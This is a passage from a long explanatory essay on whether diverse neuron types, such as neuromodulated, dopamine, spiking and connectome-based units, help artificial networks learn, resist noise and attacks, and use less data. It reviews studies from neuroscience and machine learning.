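Suppose a neuron sends signals to two others, both of the same type, through weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and those two carry error signals of 0.3 and 0.1. If we ignore the neurons' activity for simplicity, the first neuron's indirect contribution is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. A diffusing chemical cannot carry a separate weight for each pair of neurons, so the model uses the average weight between the sender's type and the receivers' type. This gives an estimate of 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.20. Receptors set this average, which can be negative for inhibitory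 neurons.

The test network had six types of spiking neuron, which differed in whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, whether their firing threshold adapted, and whether they connected to the output. The network learned to produce a wavy signal, to detect whether two cues 750 ms apart matched, and to indicate after a delay whether more cues had appeared on the left or the right.

On all three tasks, the network learned better with the local signals than with e-prop alone, though exact gradients still worked best. Liu reports these results as learning curves, not as a single score. The local signals also brought the direction of the updates closer to that of the exact gradient. The advantage was largest when few neurons connected to the output, because e-prop alone then leaves many neurons without any signal.

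Cell types help here by compressing information, so that each cell doesn't need a separate signal. An artificial network can simply compute those separate signals, and Liu and colleagues' network learned slightly better when they replaced the averages with the individual weights. The rule might still be useful on low-power chips, since it does not need to store the network's history over a whole sequence. *Biologically-plausible backpropagation through arbitrary timespans via local neuromodulators* (2022), a follow-up by the same team, extends the idea to longer chains of neurons.

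A newer experiment suggests that the signals can help without being specific to cell types. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, placed spiking neurons on a grid and gave the network only 10% of the possible feedback connections. The error signal spread from each neuron to its eight neighbours, whatever their type, and faded with time. This spread improved e-prop on versions of the same three tasks, but made little difference when feedback was dense.

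Shuffling the neurons' positions on the diffusion grid hardly affected learning, although the original layout brought the updates slightly closer to the exact gradient on two tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving every neuron some error signal, even an imprecise one. The published comparisons do not include type-specific signals in the same network, so they cannot show how much cell types add.

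Combining two modulators can also make learning more selective. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (2025) models the striatum. In the model, dopamine reaches all the groups of neurons that represent different actions. A brief pause in acetylcholine marks the group whose action the animal has just taken, and only that group's synapses change. This model learned better than an earlier one without acetylcholine. An engineer could get the same selectivity by multiplying each update by 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others.

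### Dopamine neurons that learn different values

The best evidence that diverse units help with learning from reward comes from dopamine neurons. In the standard account, they signal a prediction error, the difference between the reward r that an animal receives and the value V that it expected. The animal then updates its expectation:

V ← V + η(r − V)

Here η is the learning rate. If rewards vary, V settles around their average. Distributional reinforcement learning instead uses many values, each with separate learning rates for better-than-expected rewards (η⁺) and worse-than-expected rewards (η⁻).

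Suppose the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A value stops changing on average when η⁺(10 − V) = η⁻V, so V = 10η⁺/(η⁺ + η⁻). Three units with different ratios learn these values:

| η⁺ : η⁻ | Reward is always 5 | Reward is 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 : 1 | 5 | 7.5 |

The three units together can distinguish the gamble from the certain reward, which the balanced unit cannot do alone. With enough different ratios, a population can represent the whole distribution of rewards.

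Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and it helped programs play Atari games better. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice vary in a similar way, some "optimistic" and others "pessimistic". *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later found the same kind of diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex, including differences in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

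A 2025 study in *Nature* connected the idea to two cell types. Adam Lowet, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues trained mice to associate smells with different distributions of water rewards, according to Harvard MCB's *How Brains (and AI) Use Variability in Rewards to Bolster Learning*. Many neurons in the striatum distinguished two distributions with the same average but different spreads, and removing dopamine weakened this effect.

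The striatum's two main classes of neuron have different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2. Synapses on D1 neurons tend to strengthen when a reward is better than expected, and those on D2 neurons when it is worse. The researchers' model predicted that D1 neurons would represent the upper part of the distribution and D2 neurons the lower part. Recordings matched this prediction, and raising or lowering either type's activity changed the animals' behaviour as the model predicted. These results are stronger evidence than the atlases' gene-expression data that a difference between cell types has a function.

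Dopamine neurons also differ in how much they discount delayed rewards. A reward of size R that arrives after t steps is worth R × γᵗ now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A neuron with γ = 0.5 assigns the same value, 0.5, to a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after two steps. A second neuron with γ = 0.9 assigns them values of 0.9 and 1.62, so together the neurons can distinguish the two rewards.

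Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model from many small agents, each with its own discount factor γ. Together, the agents discounted delayed rewards hyperbolically, meaning steeply at first and then more gradually. For example, if the values of γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ after a delay t is 1/(t + 1). Two 2025 studies in *Nature* found related variety in the dopamine neurons of mice. Paul Masset and colleagues found that the neurons had different discount factors, and Margarida Sousa and colleagues showed that a population of neurons can represent both when a reward will come and how large it will be.

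This diversity is useful because it lets a system learn the distribution of possible rewards, not just their average. But an artificial agent can benefit from it without new kinds of neuron. In a common design, the hidden units are ordinary point neurons, and the network has several outputs whose loss functions differ only in a constant. The different constants train each output to predict a different part of the distribution. The striatum uses cells with different receptors for a similar purpose.

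### What artificial networks already do

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, already scales activity according to context. For each word, the network computes weights between 0 and 1 and uses them to weight the information it adds up from earlier words, so the same earlier word can contribute a lot in one sentence and almost nothing in another. Many transformers also have gated layers, which multiply the outputs of one set of units by those of another. Gating can give every unit its own multiplier, whereas a brain that releases one chemical over thousands of cells needs different receptors to make the effects selective.

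Some models also use the second form, in which m scales a change in weights. Linear attention stores earlier words in a small matrix, which it updates by adding products of two lists of numbers. If the network also computes how strongly to store each word, that strength is m, and each entry changes by m × pre × post. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, a language model from October 2025, uses a more elaborate rule of this kind, with gates that also control how fast old information fades. This memory lasts only while the model is processing a text, like H in Backpropamine.

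Adaptive optimisers resemble neuromodulators less closely. Adam, a standard choice for training large networks, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If one weight's gradient is always 0.01 and another's is always 1, plain gradient descent moves the second 100 times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. Each weight therefore has its own changing learning rate, but that rate depends on past gradients, not on what is happening to the system now.

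Dopamine can cause lasting changes in an animal's synapses after a single surprising event. Developers usually keep a language model's weights fixed once it is in use, so nothing in the model can change them in this way. Backpropamine shows that gradient descent can train a network to control its own plasticity, even if all its units are of the same basic kind, though only within short episodes.

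## Does diversity make networks more robust?

A network can be robust to one kind of disruption but not another, so noise, altered inputs, lost units and runaway activity need separate tests. Varied time constants made spiking networks less sensitive to badly chosen training settings. Studies of dendritic networks have produced conflicting results on robustness to noise, but theorists argue more generally that variety should help against it.

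### Cancelling shared noise

A neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Neurons often share part of this variation, or noise. A brain can average away the independent part by pooling more neurons, but not the shared part.

Suppose each neuron's response to a stimulus of strength s is

response = gain × s + shared noise + private noise

where the shared noise has a variance of 0.1 and the private noise a variance of 0.9. Averaging N identical neurons leaves noise with a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/N. That is 0.19 for 10 neurons and 0.109 for 100, and it never falls below 0.1. However many neurons the brain adds, they are worth no more than ten neurons with independent noise.

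Now suppose half the neurons have a gain of 2 and half a gain of 1. If s is 4 and the shared noise is 0.3, the two halves respond with 8.3 and 4.3 on average. If the shared noise is −0.3, they respond with 7.7 and 3.7. The difference is 4 both times, so subtracting one half from the other recovers s. The typical error (standard deviation) of each method is:

| Number of neurons | Averaging all neurons | Subtracting one half from the other |
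|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Averaging would give the same errors if every neuron had a gain of 1.5, so diverse gains don't help a decoder that weights all neurons equally. With ten neurons, subtraction does worse than averaging because it cancels part of the signal but not each neuron's independent noise.

*Implications of neuronal diversity on population coding* (Shamir and Sompolinsky, 2006) analysed larger populations and found that, when the neurons varied, information grew in proportion to the number of cells despite the shared noise. The population vector, a common decoder that averages the neurons' preferred stimuli weighted by their responses, could not extract this information. A simple learning rule could find suitable decoder weights.

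Shared noise can improve accuracy. If its variance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while each neuron's total noise variance stays at 1, less of the noise is private to each neuron, and the error of subtraction with 1,000 neurons falls from 0.06 to 0.045. *The effect of noise correlations in populations of diversely tuned neurons* (Ecker, Berens and colleagues, 2011) traced a similar improvement to a fall in noise entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the noise is overall. With noise entropy held constant, correlations made no difference to accuracy in very large populations.

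### Where cancellation fails

No decoder can cancel noise that looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. If a lamp flickers, the stimulus s changes by ε before it reaches the neurons, which then respond with 2(s + ε) and s + ε. No combination of these responses separates s from ε. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* explains that correlations of this form limit the information that even arbitrarily large populations can carry. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of such correlations in recordings of responses to moving patterns.

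Even when cancellation works, its benefit may be limited. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* argues that varied firing rates in broadly tuned neurons roughly restore the performance of neurons with independent noise, but do not improve on it much. Neurons with opposite preferences can exceed that level. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* gives an example with two neurons and two stimuli, where each neuron responds to a different stimulus. Their information is 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation of their noise, so it doubles as ρ rises from 0 to 0.5.

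More diversity is not always better. *Intermediate intrinsic diversity enhances neural population coding* (2013) found that the benefit to population coding came at intermediate levels of diversity in a model based on recorded mitral cells.

The main limitation for artificial networks is that the argument requires only varied responses, which units of the same kind can produce. Gains of 1 and 2 are different weights, and training can produce both, along with the decoder that subtracts one response from the other.

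### A noisy model of the visual cortex

Better evidence for built-in variety comes from a simulation of a patch of the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, trained the weights of a model that other researchers had built from anatomical and electrical data. The model has 51,978 spiking neurons in five layers. Each neuron follows one of 111 versions of the same equation, fitted to recordings from 111 real cells. The versions differ in properties such as resting voltage and recovery after a spike. Most connections are between neighbours, and the probability that two neurons connect depends on both their types.

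After training on five visual tasks at once, the model averaged 94.3% accuracy with realistic noise in its neurons. With noise ten times as strong, it still reached 84.5%, compared with about 42% for guessing. Training with realistic noise, weak noise or none gave virtually the same accuracy, so noise during training was not the reason for this robustness.

The researchers changed one feature at a time to find out what did matter. In one control, they replaced the 111 versions with one generic excitatory neuron and one generic inhibitory neuron. In another, they kept the varied neurons but replaced the layered, local wiring with the same number of random connections. Each change made the model less robust to noise in its neurons and images. The wiring had a larger effect than the varied neurons on learning speed and accuracy without extra noise.

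The simulations also link this robustness to shared noise. In the full model, the patterns of activity that distinguished stimuli were nearly independent of the largest patterns of noise. Removing either the varied neurons or the layered wiring made the two kinds of pattern overlap more.

A second explanation, that networks are more robust when fewer patterns of activity hold most of the variance, fits the results less well. The variance of a network's nth-largest independent pattern falls roughly as n^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the first. With α = 0.5, it has about a third, so the network encodes more fine detail but is more sensitive to noise. The full model was more robust than convolutional networks and had a larger α, as the theory predicts. But the simplified control networks had an even larger α and were less robust than the full model, which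 contradicts the theory.

The test of variety is also limited because it compares the 111 versions with one generic pair rather than with the best uniform neurons the researchers could find. A better-chosen pair might have closed some of the gap.

The comparison with convolutional networks is narrower because it used only handwritten digits with random noise added to the pixels. Convolutional networks were more accurate than the V1 model on clean digits, but their accuracy fell much faster as noise increased. Training them on one level of noise did not make them robust to other levels. Chen and colleagues suspect a major reason for the V1 model's robustness is that each neuron receives a mean of 278 inputs, so it can average over many more pixels than a convolutional unit can. The fixed filters that process images before they reach the V1 model also helped. Putting those filters in front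 of a convolutional network with feedback made it markedly more robust.

### Altered and adversarial images

Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues had already tested a fixed front end on a larger scale in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020). Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first part of an image classifier with a simplified model of primate V1 and trains only the rest of the network. The V1 model contains filters for edges of different orientations and sizes, two kinds of output modelled on simple and complex cells, and random noise that grows with a unit's response.

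They tested it on ImageNet photographs with common corruptions, such as blur and snow, and with adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that an attacker calculates from the network's own weights to cause an error. They compared it with two training methods. Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data, while data augmentation adds other altered copies, in this case with noise and changed textures. All four networks below are versions of ResNet50 (accuracies in per cent):

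| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Data augmentation | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |

VOneNet resisted adversarial attacks almost as well as adversarially trained networks did, and it lost much less accuracy on clean images. It barely improved accuracy on corrupted images, while data augmentation raised it by nearly 14 points.

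The researchers removed parts of VOneNet's front end and found that each contributed to robustness, and that the noise was especially important against attacks. But in the mouse model, noise during training made little difference. The tests differ, because an attacker searches for the exact change that will fool a network, and noise that varies each time makes this search harder. VOneNet's success is weak evidence about mixed units, because its filters differ only in their weights. Its two kinds of output add a little built-in variety, but the front end also has several other features that an ordinary network lacks.

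Training on more and broader data has produced larger gains on unfamiliar images, without requiring a mixture of neuron types. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an ordinary ResNet101 both scored 76.2% on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP recognised 88.9% of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, and the ResNet only 37.7%. Alex Fang and colleagues found in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* (2022) that the main cause of CLIP's robustness was the diversity of its training images, rather than their number or the use of captions.

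### Losing units

Diversity can make a network more vulnerable to damage. If one of 100 identical neurons dies, the average output hardly changes. But if a circuit cancels shared noise by combining a single neuron with a gain of 2 and a single neuron with a gain of 1, losing either one brings the noise back. A diverse circuit therefore needs spare copies of each type to tolerate such losses.

Losing one type of neuron can be serious in a real brain. In 2005, Inma Cobos and colleagues reported that mice lacking the gene Dlx1 lose particular subtypes of inhibitory neuron and develop epilepsy. The remaining inhibitory neurons evidently cannot compensate fully.

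In the model of the mouse's visual cortex, a pool of 30 neurons signaled each decision. In earlier work on one of the tasks, the same group found that two neurons from the trained pool were almost as accurate as the whole pool. The pool therefore contained many redundant neurons, but this does not show that varied neurons tolerate damage better than uniform ones. Artificial networks can acquire similar redundancy through dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

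### Runaway activity

During many seizures, large groups of neurons fire too much and too synchronously. Varied firing thresholds should make this less likely, because a rise in input then activates neurons gradually. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.8 millivolts (mV), a 4 mV rise in input can push at most about 20% of neurons over their thresholds. With a standard deviation of 4.4 mV, the maximum is about 35%. Each newly active neuron may then excite others.

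Those standard deviations come from human tissue. Rich, Moradi Chameh and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of neuronal heterogeneity in epileptogenic human tissue impairs network resilience*, recorded from excitatory neurons in layer 5 of cortex that surgeons had removed. They measured how far each neuron's resting voltage was from its firing threshold. Relative to the average, the spread of this distance was:

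| Tissue | Neurons | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal cortex where seizures began | 13 | 20.3% |
| Frontal cortex from tumour patients without seizures | 12 | 40.8% |
| Temporal cortex outside the seizure zone | 77 | 37.1% |

The team put these levels of variety into a simulated circuit of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and slowly increased its input. Firing and synchrony rose gradually with the normal spread among excitatory neurons, but synchrony rose sharply with the smaller spread. In a mathematical analysis, the circuit had more than one possible steady state, and could jump abruptly between them, only when both populations had little variety.

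The model also explains the puzzling finding that neurons from the seizure zone fired less than the others in response to a given current. In a varied population, the most excitable neurons respond even to weak input, which raises the average. A uniform population can therefore look less excitable on average and still be more likely to synchronise suddenly.

The evidence from patients is limited, however. Rich and colleagues had only 13 neurons from seizure zones and could not measure variety among human inhibitory neurons. They also note that seizures might cause the loss of variety, since neurons that repeatedly receive the same input may become more alike. Synapses may matter as well. Márquez, Martínez-Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy*, found several changes in the synapses of layer 5 neurons but no increase in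 excitability at the cell body.

Variety among neurons does not guarantee protection. *Heterogeneity of voltage gated sodium current density between neurons decorrelates spiking* found that differences in sodium current between neurons made them less synchronised in mice with a genetic form of epilepsy.

Runaway activity can also occur in artificial networks with feedback, as it did in the largest uniform networks in Perez-Nieves and colleagues' birdsong experiment. Engineers can prevent it in other ways, such as normalisation.

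### Reliability in current models

The best AI models are still less consistent than their scores on ordinary tests suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

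Requiring 16 correct answers in a row magnifies small error rates. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly and at random, it would pass about 70% of the groups of 16. It passed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

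An AI judge classified 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models as errors of visual perception, especially in judging positions and counting objects. More reasoning helped much less with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

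People also make mistakes on such questions. Individuals answered 90.8% of a sample from *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, even after the researchers had removed questions that more than one person in four got wrong. People's scores can't be compared directly with models' scores, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed. People and models also found different categories hard, with people doing best on the visual questions and models doing worst on them.

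These results don't show that uniform units cause the models' inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues compared finished models from three companies and did not vary the units inside them. The models' visual errors could also come from their training data or from the way they convert images into numbers. Scores on the same test also differed widely between versions of one company's models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passing 49.7% of the groups and Claude Fable 5.2 passing 73.7%.

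## Does diversity reduce the data needed to learn?

A child hears on the order of 100 million words by adolescence. Large language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 200,000 times as much text as the child hears. Fan and colleagues listed heavy data use as a weakness that new kinds of unit might remedy. But the gap has many possible causes, and its true size is uncertain.

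### How large is the gap?

Counting words leaves out what a child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, which gives a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Qwen3's training text, at 4 bytes per token, is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. However, one moment of vision is usually much like the next, so most of the child's bytes add little information. Blind children also learn to talk at roughly the same ages as sighted ones.

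Evolution could count as earlier training, but a genome is too small to list a brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the list for the human cortex would be 100,000 to a million times too long. A child can therefore inherit wiring rules and rewards, but not the equivalent of a trained network's full set of weights.

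The child and the model also learn different things. A language model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what a twelve-year-old knows.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting the data. Entrants train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers test its grammar and other skills. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the first year's text was developmentally plausible, meaning similar to what a child would hear, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

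Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winners of the first contest scored higher on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. The winners were modified transformers. Many other entrants tried a curriculum, such as starting with easier text, mostly without success. The best entry in the second contest combined the standard training tasks of predicting the next word and filling in blanks. No entry beat the organisers' baselines in the track that added images. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

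The contest has since spread to other languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) covers Chinese alone. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on so little text mostly reflects its inductive bias, which includes its architecture, training method and starting weights. If so, built-in differences between units ought to matter most at this scale. Yet the winners of the first two contests did well without a mixture of neuron types.

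More computation can also make up for less text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, pulled the weights towards zero much more strongly than usual, and averaged the predictions of several models that all had the same design. They estimated that this combination could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

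### Separating the possible causes

In the interview with Patel, Adam Marblestone lists four things that might explain why people learn from so little data: the brain's architecture, its learning rule, its starting weights and its cost functions. He suspects that AI researchers have neglected the cost functions most, and these could act as a curriculum if different ones switch on at different stages of development. He also suggests that the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model learns to predict only the next token.

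A learner can also get by with less data by choosing it well or using it more than once. An infant can shake a toy to find out whether it rattles, instead of waiting for someone else to shake it. A brain can learn from the same event many times by replaying the memory.

Wiring, like varied units, is part of the architecture, and it can reduce the data needed to learn without any change to the units. Suppose a linear unit has 30 unknown weights. Even without noise, it takes 30 examples to determine them. If a wiring rule divides the weights into four groups and makes the weights in each group equal, four well-chosen examples are enough. Varied units can increase the data needed if training has to find their settings, because each setting is another unknown.

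To isolate the effect of varied units, an experimenter would train two networks, one with varied units and the other the best uniform network, using the same connections, starting weights, loss function and examples. The experimenter would then count how many examples each needed to reach the same score. Testing a third network, with the varied settings shuffled among its units, would show whether it matters which unit has which setting.

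The speech experiments by Perez-Nieves and colleagues are a fairly close test of whether diversity reduces the data needed to learn. After training on the same recordings, their varied networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate than uniform ones, so the varied networks would presumably have needed fewer recordings to reach the uniform networks' accuracy. But accuracy on the full dataset does not show how many fewer.

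### Controllers based on animal circuits

Some of the largest savings in data come from studies of movement, which change several features of a network at once. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022) turned the swimming circuit of the roundworm *C. elegans* into a controller for a simulated swimmer with five joints. Each joint has a unit on each side that detects bending at the joint in front. The unit excites the muscle on its own side and inhibits the opposite muscle, which passes a wave of bending down the body. Two oscillators, units that produce a rhythm without input, start the wave.

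All the joints share the same weights, so the controller has only four parameters to train, compared with 73,226 in an ordinary network with two hidden layers. The controller swam well before any training, needed far less experience than the ordinary network to improve, and ended up almost as good. Adding or removing joints after training did not stop it from swimming.

Bhattasali and colleagues then removed features of the design to see which ones mattered. The controller failed to learn without fixed signs that made each connection excitatory or inhibitory, but it could learn without them once the researchers filled in all the missing connections. The starting weights explained the controller's good early performance, and sharing weights between joints saved a little more data. The researchers did not remove the oscillators, the one special kind of unit, so it is unclear how much of the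 saving came from them.

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024), a successor study using a four-legged robot, has the same limitation. It based the robot's controller on circuits in the spinal cords of mammals, with two kinds of unit, ordinary ones and oscillators. When learning to run over bumpy ground, the controller reached its final performance about 8 million time steps before an ordinary network did. The controller had 92 parameters after training and the ordinary network had 79,372, but smaller ordinary networks learned worse, so small size alone does not explain why the controller needed less data. On a physical robot, the circuit-based controller walked in most trials, while the ordinary network fell over at once.

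The researchers hand-tuned the part that generates the rhythm, starting from the connection strengths in an earlier computer model of spinal circuits, and kept it fixed during training. The 8 million steps therefore don't account for the knowledge that went into the design. A fairer test would give an ordinary network the same ready-made rhythm.

The newest version controls a realistic rat body with 38 joints or groups of joints. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, trained it without recordings of real rats to copy. It earned at least as much reward as ordinary networks and moved more naturally, switching from a walk to a trot to a bound as it sped up. The earlier four-legged design also had ordinary and rhythmic units but earned only about half as much reward in the rat's body, so the newer design's extra layers, delays and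 trunk control evidently mattered.

In the rat model, silencing two types of spinal neuron, V0v and V0d, replaced the trot with a bound, as happens in mice that lack these neurons. Silencing a third type, V3, left the trot intact. The model uses the same basic equation for V0 and V3 neurons, so the effects differ because the neurons are connected differently, not because they compute different functions.

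### Learning with a fly's wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and trained it to detect movement. Researchers can map every connection in a circuit but, as Lappalainen and colleagues point out, cannot yet measure how each neuron in it responds over time. The conference version, *Connectome and task predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), reports that the network's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies.

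In the fly model, all neurons of the same type shared a time constant and a resting voltage, and connections between the same two types shared a strength. This left 734 parameters to train for about 1.5 million connections. Cell types simplify the problem by making many neurons alike, as shared weights do in the swimmer. The study was about predicting neural activity, so it does not show that the fly's wiring reduces the data needed to learn a task.

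Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, come closer to separating wiring from varied units. Their network used the wiring of a whole fly brain to control a simulated fly. Every neuron applied the same learned function, but each also had its own learned settings, which could represent properties such as excitability. The network first imitated an ordinary network that could already walk, and then improved by trial and error. The errors in the fly's orientation after training were, in degrees:

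| Controller | Slow walk in a straight line | Faster walk with a sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, real synapse strengths, individual settings | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring, real synapse strengths, no settings | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Fly wiring, equal strengths, individual settings | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Fly wiring, equal strengths, no settings | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Shuffled wiring, equal strengths, individual settings | 7.8 | 13.6 |
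| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The third row is the right comparison for the shuffled wiring, because both networks had equal synapse strengths and individual settings. On the straight walk, the fly's wiring reduced the error by almost three degrees, while individual settings made little difference. On the sharp turn, with equal strengths, the fly's wiring and individual settings each reduced the error by between two and three degrees. With real synapse strengths, the settings helped less, and one set for each broad class of neuron worked about as well as individual settings.

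Varied units may therefore help with difficult movements, but removing the units' individual settings also removes trainable parameters. The table shows final errors, not how much data each network needed. During imitation, the network with the fly's wiring learned in fewer updates than the one with shuffled wiring. But only the network with the fly's wiring had the fly's real synapse strengths, and Jin and colleagues did not report learning speed without individual settings.

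### Inheriting a good start

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who worked on the swimmer, argues that animals are no better at learning than machines and rely on innate structure instead. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability could pass through a "genomic bottleneck", the limit a small genome places on the instructions for building a large brain. They trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network took a binary label for each of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) starts from the same bottleneck but studies wiring rules based on cell type.

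The small networks had only 1,973 parameters, but they generated the 636,010 parameters that a larger network needed to recognise handwritten digits. The larger network was 94% accurate before any further training. On CIFAR-10, a similar system started at 76% accuracy, compared with 10% for random weights and 89% for a fully trained network. With further training, however, it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had been trained to 76%.

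The larger network needed less data to learn, but producing its starting weights had already used data. For the digits, training alternated between the larger network and the small ones 500 times, using 10,000 images each time, for a total of 5 million image presentations. Animals benefit similarly, since an individual doesn't have to repeat its ancestors' experience.

Some of the benefit carried over to new tasks. When the small network generated the first layer after training on CIFAR-10, the larger network needed 3.2 passes through a set of house-number photographs to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied the trained layer directly. A simulated cheetah with generated weights also adapted faster to stronger gravity than one with copied weights. But weights generated for recognizing digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothing.

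In another test, the researchers shuffled the weights generated for digits. Accuracy fell to chance, but the network still learned much faster than one with standard random weights, so the spread of weight sizes helped even without the right pattern of connections. All these networks used ordinary units, and the whole benefit came from their starting weights.

### Two hours of Atari

Networks of uniform units can also learn from scratch with little data. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program makes 100,000 decisions in each of 26 video games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames of each game, or about 1.9 hours of play at 60 frames a second. That is roughly as much practice as the human tester whose scores serve as the standard had. Early deep learning systems often trained on 200 million frames, 500 times as many.

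In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans ahead. Its mean score across the games was almost twice the tester's, and its median was just above the tester's. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), by Max Schwarzer and colleagues, introduced BBF, which does not plan ahead. Its mean was more than twice the tester's, although its median was slightly below. Like EfficientZero, BBF used ordinary units, but it had a larger network than usual, partly reset it at intervals, and trained on each stored moment about 250 times on average.

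These programs still did worse than the tester on many games, and a person can do many things besides play Atari. But much of a person's speed at a new game can come from prior knowledge. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that players could no longer use what they knew about objects such as ladders and keys. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

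### Neurons in a dish

Cultured neurons have no such knowledge of the world. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, connected human and mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. The cultures' play improved within minutes.

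*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, 2024) compared these results with those of three standard learning algorithms. Given the same playing time, the cultures improved more than the algorithms. Limiting playing time is a reasonable way to test sample efficiency, and the researchers tried several ways of presenting the game to the algorithms.

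The choice of algorithms was less fair. All three (DQN, A2C and PPO) usually train for far longer, and the comparison left out systems built for limited data, such as EfficientZero or BBF. Simplified Pong also requires only moving the paddle towards the ball. A controller with a few weights might learn to do this quickly, while a deep network has thousands of weights to adjust. The cultures improved faster at the start but remained poor players, so the results do not show that they would reach skilled play sooner.

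Even if cultured neurons do learn from fewer samples, the cause might be their learning rules, their constant background activity or the form of the feedback. The researchers did not compare mixed cultures with more uniform ones. To test whether the mixture helps, researchers could grow some cultures from one type of neuron and others from several, then give both the same game and feedback.

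## How alike are the parts of today's large AI models?

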